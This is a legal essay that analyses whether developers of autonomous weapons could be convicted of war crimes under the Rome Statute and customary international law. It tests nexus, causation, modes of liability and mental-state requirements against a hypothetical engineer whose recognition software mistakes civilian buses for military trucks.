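# Whether developers of autonomous weapons can be liable for war crimes

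## The 2014 article and the law it applies

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once it has been activated. Armed forces already use such weapons. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, they use them against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision, although these limits on targets and locations have begun to loosen. A war crime is a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a court can punish an individual. If an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians, the first individuals to come to mind are the soldier who launched it and the commander who gave the order, but the weapon selected the bus because of how its developers built it.

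In *Mind the Gap* (2014), Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack asked whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. The article appeared in *International Law Studies*, which the US Naval War College publishes. McCormack is a professor of law, and McFarland came to law from mechanical engineering and information technology. They define a developer as anyone who designs, programs, trains or tests the weapon before it is used, whether a soldier, contractor or commercial employee.

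McFarland and McCormack wrote during a dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a case against "killer robots", and Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) were among those who replied, in *Out of the Loop*. In April 2013 organisations from several countries launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a ban. A year later, as *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) recounts, a meeting under the United Nations convention on conventional weapons debated whether a ban was warranted. Accountability came up repeatedly, and McFarland and McCormack describe a range of opinion on it, from writers who foresaw an accountability vacuum and therefore wanted a complete ban to those who saw no new challenge and thought existing law could adapt. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) call the demand for an outright prohibition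 misguided in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which directly follows McFarland and McCormack's article in the same volume.

On developers in particular, the confident answer was short. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, quotes Michael Schmitt's view from 2013: a human must decide how to program the system, and "self-evidently" that person would be accountable for programming it to commit war crimes. This is right as far as it goes, but it deals with a programmer who builds the crime in. McFarland and McCormack went to the statutes and the case law to see what a prosecutor could do with developers more generally. (Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which came out a year later under the same main title, is a different work.)

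### From the operator to the developer

The argument starts from a claim about who controls the choice of target. A soldier with a rifle judges whether a figure is an enemy fighter and decides whether to fire. The rifle's manufacturer affects its accuracy but does not choose whom it hits. With an autonomous weapon, the soldier or commander still decides to launch, and usually chooses roughly where and when, but software identifies the target. The ICRC (2021) wrote in its position paper on these weapons that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

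*Factors Shaping the Legal Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Military Systems* (McFarland 2016) uses "decide" in a deliberately narrow sense when describing machines, to mean that the computer starts an action because of its programming, without a command from the operator at that moment. On this reading, people still make the judgement, but they make it earlier and in general terms, when they specify what counts as a target. This supports McFarland and McCormack's central proposition that as a weapon operates more autonomously, the operator in the field exercises less control and "more control will be exercised by developers of the control software". They add that a highly autonomous weapon can partly or fully displace combat personnel from their traditional roles, which makes it harder to attribute an unlawful act to those personnel or their commanders. At some point, one can no longer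 reasonably say that the operator alone decided to strike.

Four kinds of design decision carry most of this control.

The target profile describes what the weapon is to attack, such as a certain type of radar signal or a vehicle of a certain shape and heat. The military customer normally specifies the class of target, and engineers turn it into features that a sensor can measure.

Training data matter wherever the software learns from examples. Engineers collect and label the examples, or buy them. McFarland notes that training is inductive and so prone to error, because real situations always differ somewhat from the examples. A program trained on few images of buses in dust will be poor at recognising them. Human Rights Watch says bias can enter through the developers' programming or their choice of data and then affect what the weapon does later.

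The program also needs a threshold, a level of confidence above which it treats an object as a target. Engineers usually propose the figure, and the customer may approve it. Even well-meaning engineers cannot avoid a trade-off, because lowering the threshold makes a given program find more of the enemy's trucks but also mistake more buses for trucks.

Finally, there are limits on use, such as a maximum flight time, a bounded area, or a lock against operating in bad visibility. Developers build in these limits, commanders may set their values for a particular mission, and states can require them by policy. In a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Paul Scharre reads the 2023 US directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography (CNAS, 2023). The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. This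 could matter a good deal to a prosecutor, because without records it may be impossible to show who chose which data.

The control that leaves the battlefield spreads over engineers, testers, managers and the officials who write the requirements. Some control also stays on the battlefield. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC distinguishes three stages at which humans can control such a weapon: development and testing, the commander's decision to activate it, and intervention while it is running. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from fighters, and launches it where the two mix, has made the same kind of choice as a commander who misuses a conventional weapon. Winter concludes that criminal responsibility should shift along with influence, but that seems too quick. The shift is a good reason to look at developers, but influence over an outcome does not establish guilt, and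 a prosecutor would still have to prove the elements of a crime.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The main text is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines its crimes. Article 25 gives the Court jurisdiction only over natural persons (human beings), so it cannot try the company that sold the weapon or the state that bought it. A state may be responsible for the violation under a separate body of law, so *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) treats state responsibility separately. As for the weapon itself, Winter reports that a group of government experts meeting under the UN weapons convention agreed in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

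The standard example here is the war crime of attacking civilians, in Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Statute. McFarland (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses it too. In an international armed conflict the prosecutor must prove three kinds of thing:

1. A prohibited act. The perpetrator directed an attack, and the object of the attack was the civilian population or individual civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting.
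2. A mental element, or mens rea. The perpetrator intended those civilians to be the object of the attack.
3. A nexus. The conduct took place in the context of an armed conflict and was associated with it, and the perpetrator knew the facts that made it an armed conflict.

The war crime of attacking civilians does not require anyone to die, and an attacker who honestly believed the victims were soldiers has not committed it, however many were killed. This makes autonomous weapons awkward for criminal law. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) gives examples of what such a weapon could do, such as sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or down a passenger jet. Each would look like a war crime, even though no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. Where a crime's definition does not set its own mental element, Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge. On the strict reading in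 Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), merely taking a risk does not meet that requirement.

A person can also be guilty without having launched anything. The legal forms in which people take part in a crime are its modes of liability, and Article 25(3) lists them:

- (a) committing the crime, whether alone, jointly with others, or through another person;
- (b) ordering, soliciting or inducing it;
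- (c) aiding, abetting or otherwise assisting it for the purpose of facilitating it, which includes providing the means;
- (d) contributing in some other way to a crime by a group with a common purpose;
- (e) inciting others to genocide, directly and publicly;
- (f) attempting a crime.

Article 28 adds the responsibility of commanders and other superiors for their subordinates' crimes. Someone who commits a crime under Article 25(3)(a) is a principal, while someone who helps another person commit it under Article 25(3)(c) is an accessory. The distinction matters for developers because building a weapon looks at first sight much more like providing the means for an attack than carrying one out.

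Besides the Rome Statute, the relevant law includes customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of states. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Sierra Leone relied on it, and their rules on assistance differ in places from the ICC's. McFarland's book draws on both bodies of law.

### The engineer and the bus

A hypothetical case will make the elements easier to test. In peacetime, an engineer at a private company finishes a target-recognition program meant to find military trucks. In dust, it labels 3 of every 100 civilian buses as military trucks. The company delivers a weapon that uses the program. Two years later, a war begins between the buyer and a neighbouring state. A commander launches the weapon over a dusty road, and it destroys a civilian bus carrying passengers.

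The program has a 3 per cent chance of mislabelling any single bus in dust. If the weapon comes across 100 buses in dust during a war, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real errors would probably cluster, because the same dust and the same model of bus recur, and this would change the figure. An engineer could truthfully describe the same test result as a small risk to each bus or as a near certainty that some bus will get the wrong label.

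What the engineer did and knew can vary, and four variants cover most of the ground:

- *Sabotage.* The engineer writes the fault into the program on purpose, so that the weapon will attack buses.
- *The known plan.* The engineer leaves the program as it is, but knows that the buyer plans to attack civilians with the weapon.
- *The known error rate.* The engineer has seen the test results and knows about the 3 in 100. The engineer wishes no civilian any harm and knows of no criminal plan.
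- *The missing test.* The engineer never tested the program in dust and should have done so. The error rate comes to light only after the attack.

In the variant with the known plan, the commander who launches the weapon wants to hit civilians. In the others, the commander believes the weapon will attack military trucks.

Sabotage gives a prosecutor the strongest case, but it is probably the rarest situation. Winter points out that programmers have little to gain from corrupting a weapon and work in teams whose members would notice. A known error rate is more realistic, since engineers will seldom be able to deliver a recognition program that makes no mistakes.

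### The obstacles in the article

McFarland and McCormack describe the most likely modes of criminal responsibility for developers, then the difficulties with them. McFarland's book reuses parts of the article in its discussion of developers, which covers threshold requirements, physical perpetration, common criminal purpose, conduct before the event, aiding and abetting, commission through another person, and mens rea.

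The best-known obstacle is timing. Peretko (2015), in *The Act of Killing*, cites the article for the point that weapons which developers complete in peacetime, or in the lead-up to a war, do not meet the requirement of coinciding in time with an armed conflict. The engineer's work on the recognition program ended two years before the war. If that objection holds without exception, it rules out liability for war crimes in all four variants, including sabotage, however wicked the engineer was. That result is strange enough to justify looking closely at what the nexus requires.

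Another obstacle is that a developer can be an accessory only if there is a principal who committed the crime. A machine cannot form an intention, and Rethinking SLIC, citing the article on this point, observes that the elements of a crime may therefore be impossible to establish. The weapon cannot be the principal, and a commander who mistook the bus for a truck may not be one either.

The developer's own state of mind also matters. Winter reads McFarland and McCormack as assuming that aiding and abetting would apply to software developers much as it did to the suppliers of Zyklon B, the poison gas used in Nazi death camps. A British military court convicted two of those suppliers in 1946. The comparison fits an engineer who knows of the buyer's plan, but it fits badly if the engineer knows only an error rate, because the suppliers' guilt depended on their knowing what the camps did with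 the gas. Winter doubts that aiding and abetting would apply to developers in more than a few cases.

The article concludes cautiously that developers' novel contributions to these weapons raise the potential for holding them accountable, but that the complexities of existing statute and case law "may present significant obstacles to establishing developer liability". This falls short of claiming that no developer could ever be guilty, and it is not an argument for a ban. McFarland's later position is consistent with that. In the book's chapter on accountability, McFarland finds that state responsibility alone is unlikely to restrain violations sufficiently, and sees value in reviewing weapons before their use. The book's main conclusion, as quoted in Courtney Westphal's review, is that the law of armed conflict presents "no impenetrable barriers" to developing and using autonomous weapons.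 McFarland therefore did not think that the difficulty of convicting developers made the weapons themselves unlawful.

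## The developer's act: its timing, its effect and the crime it assists

Developers finish most of their work before a war begins. Peretko takes from McFarland and McCormack the objection that such work lacks the nexus with an armed conflict, and explains that the law of armed conflict applies only once hostilities have started. Rethinking SLIC raises the same objection to prosecuting programmers.

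The ICC's formula, conduct that "took place in the context of and was associated with" an armed conflict, comes from the Elements of Crimes, which helps the judges interpret the offences. The ICTY developed a fuller test. In *Tadić* (1995), its appeal judges held that a crime need only be closely related to the hostilities, even if nobody was fighting where it happened. In *Kunarac* (2002), they explained that a close relation does not require the conflict to have caused the crime, but the conflict must have played a substantial part in the perpetrator's ability or decision to commit it, the manner of committing it, or its purpose. ICC judges used much the same test in *Katanga* (2014).

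The attack on the bus easily meets this test. The commander launches the weapon against what look like enemy trucks, and does so because there is a war. It is harder to show that the engineer's work meets the test, because no conflict existed when that work ended.

### Whose conduct needs the link

The timing objection conflates two things that a prosecutor might have to prove: that the crime took place in an armed conflict, and that the accused contributed to it during one.

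If the prosecutor charges the engineer as a principal, the engineer's own conduct is the crime, so a court would have to decide when that conduct took place. If it consisted of writing code, it ended in peacetime and the charge fails. But the offence is directing an attack, and one can argue that a saboteur directs the attack when the weapon strikes, much as someone who hides a time bomb in peacetime attacks when it goes off. Bo (2024) argues similarly in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that programmers' control begins with the act of programming and can continue until their decisions take effect in the conflict. That is plausible for sabotage, where the engineer has in effect already chosen the target. It is less plausible for an engineer who delivered a program in good faith and then had nothing more to do with it, because causing a later effect is not the same as controlling it.

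An accessory's act is separate from the crime it assists. The commander's crime must have a nexus to an armed conflict, but the engineer's help need only be connected to that crime. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute supports this reading because it expressly covers providing the means for a crime, which people normally do beforehand. The ICTY's statute also covered help with "planning, preparation or execution". A defence lawyer could reply that the introduction to the Elements of Crimes applies the elements to everyone liable under Article 25, including accessories. But it applies them *mutatis mutandis*, that is, with the necessary changes. Nobody thinks that an accessory must personally direct an attack at civilians, so it would be odd to carry over only the requirement of timing.

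The ICTY's case law also supports holding developers liable, though less than it first seems to. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, cites two appeal judgments for the rule that help may be remote from the crime in time and place: *Delalić* (2001), at paragraph 352, and *Blaškić* (2004), at paragraph 48. The *Blaškić* judges accepted that help may come before, during or after the crime. Coco concludes that a developer could be responsible despite being far removed from the weapon's deployment.

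Both cases, however, arose from a war already under way. *Delalić* concerned a prison camp at Čelebići in Bosnia in 1992, and *Blaškić* concerned a Bosnian Croat commander and crimes in central Bosnia between 1992 and 1994. The judges considered how distant help could be from the crime, but they did not have to decide whether help counts if it ended before any conflict began. The suppliers of Zyklon B also delivered their gas during the war.

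Applying the rule to peacetime work is therefore an inference, but it seems a sound one. Suppose a dealer delivers poison gas on the eve of an invasion, knowing that the buyer will use it on villages the next morning. It would be arbitrary if the dealer's guilt depended on whether the delivery came before or after the invasion began. The engineer's interval of two years makes it harder to prove what the engineer knew about a future crime, but that difficulty concerns the engineer's state of mind rather than the timing of the act.

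Peretko's broader premise also needs qualifying, because some of the law of armed conflict applies in peacetime, including the duty to review new weapons, which Peretko describes. That duty falls on states, so a prosecutor cannot charge an engineer with breaching it. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law leaves too much to decisions that contractors and military planners make long before a conflict, and proposes a body of law on just preparation for war. Such rules would fill a gap if states adopted them, but every war crime would still require a nexus to an armed conflict.

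### Jurisdiction in time

Limits on the period a court can consider may produce a similar result for a different reason. Article 11 of the Rome Statute limits the ICC's jurisdiction to crimes committed after the Statute entered into force on 1 July 2002. For a state that joined later, jurisdiction normally begins when the Statute entered into force for that state. Article 24 also excludes responsibility under the Statute for conduct before it entered into force.

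The Rwanda tribunal, whose mandate covered only 1994, interpreted that limit strictly. The *Nahimana* appeal (2007) concerned the men behind a radio station and a newspaper that had incited hatred of the Tutsi. The judges held that both the crime and the accused's contribution to it had to fall within 1994. Earlier articles and broadcasts could be used as evidence, for instance of intent, but not as the basis for a conviction.

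*Nahimana* was about the period over which the Security Council had given a tribunal jurisdiction. The judges did not consider the nexus, because none of the convictions under appeal was for a war crime. Extending their reasoning to the nexus would protect every engineer who stopped work before the war. Article 24 does not help an engineer who finished a program in, say, 2024. Article 11 might, if the buyer's state joined the ICC after the engineer had finished and before the attack. The defence could then cite *Nahimana*, although Article 11, unlike Article 24, refers to the date of the crime rather than the date of the conduct.

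### Updates during the war

Many developers will keep working on a weapon after they deliver it. Bo notes that programmers may have to update the software or change its target parameters before or during an operation. If the company sends the army a new version of the recognition program three months into the war, the timing objection does not apply to that update.

The prosecutor would still have to connect the update to the attack on the bus. A new version with the same fault in dust would provide that connection, while a correction to the weapon's maps probably would not. Bo points out that when the work is done later, a court must consider what the programmer could foresee about a specific attack, rather than about the weapon's use in general. An engineer who has read reports of dust and civilian traffic on that front is in a worse position than one who saw only a test result two years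 earlier.

An engineer who maintains the weapon but leaves the fault alone is harder to prosecute, because that is an omission. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, in a 2022 study published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe the law on omissions as unsettled. The delegates who negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule and left it out. When the law punishes an omission, it is usually because the person had a legal duty to act, and Coco observes that makers of autonomous weapons typically owe no duty of care to the weapons' users or victims. An engineer who sends out a faulty update may therefore be easier to charge than one who sends no update.

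### Substantial contribution and causation

The engineer's work must also have made enough difference to the attack. According to Coco, the tribunals other than the ICC require an accessory to have contributed substantially to the crime or had a substantial effect on it. The accessory and the principal need not have agreed on anything. The ICC's position is less clear. Some commentators read the same threshold into Article 25(3)(c), but in *Bemba and others* (2016), a case about corrupting witnesses, the trial judges found that the article sets no minimum threshold.

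In *Blaškić* the judges said that help can be "substantial" even if the prosecutor does not show that the crime would have failed without it. The recognition program should meet any of these standards, since it selected the bus. Someone who labelled two hundred of a million training images is a much more doubtful case.

The causation requirement is stricter for a principal than for an aider. Bo's account, which considers programmers as possible perpetrators rather than aiders, is most useful here. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires that the attack cause death or injury, while the Rome Statute requires only that someone direct it. Bo thinks the difference hardly matters for programmers, because under either treaty the prosecutor has to prove a causal link between writing the code and what the weapon does.

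The usual starting point is the "but for" test, under which the accused's conduct is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. The bus would have survived without the engineer's program, but the same is true of the commander's launch, the dust and the driver's choice of road, so the test counts too many things as causes.

It also leaves open what to compare the engineer's conduct with. Suppose the engineer's program mislabels 3 buses in 100 in dust, and a better program would have mislabelled only 1 of those 3 and no others. With no other evidence, the chance that the engineer's poorer work caused this particular bus to be mislabelled is two in three, which is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the weapon had recorded its sensor data, investigators could get better evidence by running the recording through the better program.

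Bo draws on theories from national law that make foreseeability part of causation. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, separates the direct cause of a result from its many necessary conditions, partly by whether the result was foreseeable. Some German theories require that the condition be of a type that generally produces such results, and others require that the accused created or increased a risk the law was meant to prevent. Bo adds a limit based on the person's job, and argues that programmers can be held responsible for a risk if they could understand and foresee it and if preventing it was among their functional obligations.

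On this view, the known error rate is within the engineer's control, because the tests revealed it and the program's purpose was to tell trucks from buses. The failure to test for dust may well be within the engineer's control too, since a competent engineer would have foreseen dust. But Bo accepts that negligence cannot make anyone guilty of a war crime, so in the case of the missing test the prosecutor could establish causation and still fail to prove the required state of mind.

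Bo wholly or partly excludes other risks. These include many data failures, in particular wrong labels that the programmer could not foresee. Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the robustness of data to owe a duty of diligence about it. This seems too generous to an engineer who has test results. It also depends on defining a programmer narrowly as someone who writes code, although the people who choose and label the data are developers too.

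Developers share control with users. If the developers warned against using the weapon in dust and the commander ignored the warning, the resulting risk looks like the commander's. An enemy may also jam the weapon, feed it false data or disguise a target, and Bo would hold programmers to account only where they could have foreseen the attack and protected the weapon against it. Programmers do not control communication failures or "data drift", where the enemy changes its behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee and the software stops working well.

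One weakness of this account is that it relies on job descriptions. A company could divide the work so that nobody was responsible for performance in dust.

### Many contributors

Coco calls the general difficulty the "problem of many hands". In the bus case, a tester may have measured the rate of 3 in 100, a manager may have approved the confidence threshold, a contractor may have supplied the images, and the engineer may have written the code without seeing the final results. A court cannot combine one person's knowledge with another person's act, and perhaps nobody both made a decisive choice and knew what it would do.

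SIPRI describes how each decision in such a chain constrains the people further along, including the commander, which can make it hard to find where the failure lies. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that autonomous weapons operate within larger systems of people and machines, alongside software that supports targeting decisions. The error that destroyed the bus might have come from elsewhere in such a system rather than from the weapon.

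Prosecutors may respond by charging whoever was nearest to the harm. Bo cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Accident investigators found failings by both the safety driver and the company, but prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the investigation of Uber. A civilian road accident is weak evidence of what a war crimes court would do, though prosecutors there would be similarly tempted to charge the nearest person.

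Still, this is a problem of proof more than of principle. International tribunals have been able to convict people for their parts in crimes that took whole armies to commit because the participants often shared an aim, or at least knew what the others were doing. A prosecutor would not find such an aim in an engineering team that meant to build a lawful weapon.

### The missing principal

Accessory liability also requires a principal, and evidence about the engineer cannot establish that there was one. As Coco argues, if a fully autonomous system carried out all the apparently criminal conduct, there is no crime to assist unless machines acquire legal personality and the capacity for a guilty mind.

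Someone must have committed a crime, but nobody needs to have been convicted of it. In *Krstić* (2004), a case about the Srebrenica genocide, the ICTY's appeal judges accepted that an accessory can be guilty even if nobody has tried or identified the principals. An engineer could therefore still be prosecuted if the commander who committed the crime died or escaped.

In the known plan, the commander wants to hit civilians and uses the weapon to do it, so there is a principal for the engineer to assist, even though software picked out the particular bus. In the other variants, the commander expects the weapon to attack trucks and so lacks the intent required for the crime of attacking civilians. The engineer therefore has not assisted that crime.

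How much this matters depends on what the engineer knew and intended. With the missing test, everyone involved was innocent or careless, so it is not obvious that anyone should be convicted of a war crime. The saboteur plainly should be, but the prosecutor would charge that engineer as a principal instead. The troubling case between these two is an engineer who knows about the 3 in 100 and hides it from the army. Only the engineer then understands the danger, and the commander's ignorance defeats the charge of aiding.

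If the army has the figure, whether the engineer assisted a war crime may depend on which court hears the case. Suppose the commander has read the test report and still launches the weapon over a road full of buses. Coco reports that the ICTY accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. On that approach, the commander may be a principal, and the engineer could be an accessory if the engineer's own state of mind sufficed. On a strict reading of the Rome Statute, a commander who merely took a risk did not commit that crime, so the engineer could not have assisted it.

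To get round this, Scharf and Bazzy (2026), writing mainly about software that recommends targets for humans to approve, propose in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that judges treat such systems as "digital co-perpetrators". Judges could then hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on the systems in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Scharf and Bazzy present this as an adaptation of existing doctrine that needs no new rules.

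To treat the software as a co-perpetrator, judges would have to invent a guilty mind for it or stop requiring one. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether a strike can count as an act of the weapon, and Coco cites it for the view that even the most advanced of these weapons remain means of warfare. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, which leaves the ICC, at least, little room to treat the software as the principal.

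## What the developer must have known or wanted

If the software cannot be the principal, the prosecutor must prove that a human had a guilty state of mind. The required state of mind depends on the court and on whether the engineer is charged as a principal or as an aider.

### Intent and knowledge at the ICC

By default, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

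Most of the argument has been about the word "will" in Article 30. In 2007 the judges who confirmed the charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, thought that the article also covered dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a result as possible and accepts it. Two years later a different panel disagreed in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, and Lubanga's trial judges took the same stricter view in 2012. Coco cites these later decisions to show that the ICC requires a high degree of certainty about the outcome, and Justice in Conflict reports that the judges in *Katanga* reaffirmed the exclusion of dolus eventualis. An engineer who sees a real but modest chance that the weapon will hit a bus does not meet this standard.

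Even certainty may not be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The phrase about the ordinary course of events applies to consequences. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the Statute's crimes of unlawful attack punish conduct rather than a result such as death. A commander who bombs an arms factory may be certain that civilians nearby will die without making them the object of the attack. The Statute has a separate crime for attacks that the perpetrator knows will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but an engineer who finished work two years before an attack could hardly weigh that harm against the attack's military value.

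Greipl (2023) argues in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* that because learning systems are hard to predict, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that a person who used one to commit a crime was aware that the result "will" occur. This problem seems less serious for sabotage. An engineer who wants the weapon to attack buses means to cause that result, so the prosecutor does not also have to prove awareness that it will occur.

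### Recklessness under Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I applies a lower standard to attacks on civilians. The perpetrator must act "wilfully", which according to the ICRC's commentary, quoted by Coco, includes recklessness, the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The ICTY followed the commentary in *Galić*, on the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, and in *Strugar*, on the shelling of Dubrovnik. In 2013 the trial judges in *Prlić* described it as settled that intent includes dolus eventualis and excludes negligence, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces.

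The *Galić* judges also drew conclusions from the choice of weapon. According to *Attacks on civilians*, in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the ICTY's successor, the appeal judges upheld a finding that attacks with weapons that cannot discriminate between civilian and military targets were "tantamount to direct targeting of civilians". This could matter for a weapon that fires at any large vehicle, but it is harder to apply to a program that avoids the mistake with 97 of every 100 buses, even in dust. Such a program does discriminate, though imperfectly, and a court would have to decide what error rate is too high.

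Bo (2021) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* that including dolus eventualis and recklessness in the crime of attacking civilians would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an attack that relies on AI. The argument is stronger as a proposal for reform than as a prediction that the ICC will adopt this lower standard. The text leaves some room for it, since Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided" and judges could read "intentionally directing attacks" in the light of the Protocol. In 2008 the judges who confirmed the charges in *Katanga* wrote that the offence "first and foremost" covers direct intent, which does not quite rule out other mental states. But the Elements of Crimes require that the perpetrator "intended" civilians to be the object of the attack, and Article 22 requires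 judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

Bo also concedes that the lower standard would often not be met. When machines help choose targets, they change what the people involved know and foresee, and someone who did not foresee a particular risk cannot have accepted it. Bo is mainly concerned with people who carry out attacks. The standard may be easier to meet for a developer, because an engineer who has read the test results can understand the risk better than the commander does.

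Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. The engineer might argue that soldiers misidentify vehicles in dust more often than 3 times in 100. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* warns against such clean comparisons and calls it fraught to credit or blame autonomous weapons for their accuracy. Even if soldiers do worse, the risk looks unjustified if the engineer could have halved the error rate in a week but did not, or failed to tell the army about it.

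### Purpose or knowledge

An engineer can be liable for aiding a war crime without intending to attack anyone. Liability depends partly on whether the engineer knew about or wanted someone else's crime, and the ICC and the other tribunals again apply different standards.

In customary law, knowledge is enough. The *Tadić* appeal judges required awareness of the essential elements of the principal's crime, and the appeal judges in *Blaškić* and *Taylor* (2013) also applied a knowledge standard. Charles Taylor, then president of Liberia, had supplied weapons and other support to rebels who committed atrocities in Sierra Leone. *Foreign Assistance Complicity* (Greenawalt, 2016) notes that the *Taylor* judges went further than the ICTY by accepting a form of recklessness as an alternative to knowledge.

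Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute instead requires the aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. On the strictest reading, the aider must want the crime to happen. Hardly any engineer would meet that test, and even one who knows that the buyer will attack civilians would not meet it if he cares only about being paid. Knowledge can suffice, however, for contributing to a group's crime under Article 25(3)(d).

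The trial judges in *Bemba and others* (2016) applied the purpose requirement more narrowly, to the act of facilitation alone. They held that the aider must aim to facilitate the offence, and that knowing one's conduct will assist is not enough. For the principal's offence itself, the ordinary rule in Article 30 applies, so the aider must at least be aware that the offence will occur in the ordinary course of events. On this approach, the engineer need not want any civilian to die, but must intend the program to help the buyer do what the buyer is planning.

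It is unclear whether an engineer who merely fulfils the contract purposely helps with a crime. In Greenawalt's example, Nancy hands Sid a live grenade, knowing that he plans to throw it into a passing car but not caring whether he does. Nancy has purposely helped with Sid's crime if it includes getting hold of the grenade, but not if it consists only of the throwing. The first answer seems fairer, but by the same reasoning a shop assistant who sells a screwdriver to a self-declared burglar has purposely helped with a burglary, which leaves little difference between purpose and knowledge.

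One way to draw the line, which Greenawalt takes from the philosopher Antony Duff, is to ask whether the seller departed from ordinary business. The shop assistant who only sells the screwdriver has not, but one who recommends the best screwdriver for the job has intended to help, even if the motive was profit. An engineer who knows of the plan and adjusts the program to find buses would be like the second assistant. One who delivers the standard version is closer to the first, although a weapon is not a household tool and its buyer is not an anonymous customer. Greenawalt seems right to doubt that the test can decide such cases without a prior moral judgement about what counts as ordinary business.

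### Specific direction and Winter's objection

Winter argues on different grounds that developers will rarely be liable for aiding a war crime. The *Tadić* appeal judgment describes an aider's acts as "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime. Winter infers that the aider needs a high degree of interest and knowledge, and that this rules out software developers "in most, if not all, cases".

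Judges did once rely on the phrase to acquit a supplier. Momčilo Perišić, the top officer of the Yugoslav Army, had supplied the Bosnian Serb army with weapons, fuel, salaries and officers during its campaign against Sarajevo and up to the massacre at Srebrenica. The ICTY's trial judges sentenced him to 27 years, but in February 2013 the appeal judges acquitted him of aiding those crimes. They reasoned that a remote supplier was guilty only if the help was specifically directed at crimes, and that his help could have been for the Bosnian Serbs' general war effort.

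The *Taylor* appeal judges expressly rejected that requirement in September 2013, and the ICTY's own appeal judges did so in *Šainović* in January 2014 and again in *Stanišić* in December 2015. Greenawalt still calls the ICTY's case law conflicted, because the tribunal had no larger panel that could formally settle the disagreement.

Winter's objection is weak as a statement of customary law. The paragraph of *Tadić* that contains the phrase "specifically directed" also sets out the mental element, which requires the aider to know that the acts assist the principal's crime. An engineer who knows the buyer plans to commit a crime with the weapon can meet that requirement. Under *Perišić* the same engineer might have been acquitted, because most armies that commit crimes also fight lawfully and could use the weapon for either purpose.

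Requiring specific direction still has some merit. Greenawalt quotes Kevin Jon Heller's argument that without it, people who deal with organisations engaged in both lawful and unlawful acts are in an impossible position, since any help they give may end up facilitating a crime. A company that supplies an army at war could say the same. Winter may well be right that few developers will be guilty of aiding, but the better reasons for thinking so are that few of them will know of a criminal plan and that, without such a plan, there will often be no crime to assist.

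### Suppliers of gas and chemicals

McFarland and McCormack draw on the precedent of the Zyklon B trial, held before a British military court in Hamburg in March 1946. Bruno Tesch owned a firm that distributed gas for killing lice and trained people to use it. The firm sold large quantities of Zyklon B to the SS, which used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The defence argued that the firm had supplied an insecticide for disinfecting buildings. According to Greenawalt, the judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said it could convict anyone who had known that the SS would use the gas to kill people. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and both were hanged.

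The court acquitted the third defendant, Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician. The judge advocate had advised that if Drosihn could not influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz, knowing how it was used would not make him guilty. Many engineers in a large company would similarly lack influence over what the company supplies, so the case offers more support for prosecuting executives who sign contracts than for prosecuting employees who write code.

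Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the convictions would survive a requirement of specific direction, since the gas had a lawful use. Heller argued in *The Specific-Direction Requirement Would Not Have Acquitted the Zyklon-B Defendants* (2013), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, that they would, because everything the SS did was unlawful. Greenawalt questions that description of the SS and warns against treating the post-war cases as a consistent body of law. In the *Flick* case, American judges at Nuremberg convicted two industrialists who had donated to a fund that financed the SS. In the *Ministries* case, another American tribunal there acquitted the banker Karl Rasche over loans to SS enterprises, although he knew what the loans were for. The tribunal compared a bank to any other seller of a commodity, a comparison that a software company could also make about itself.

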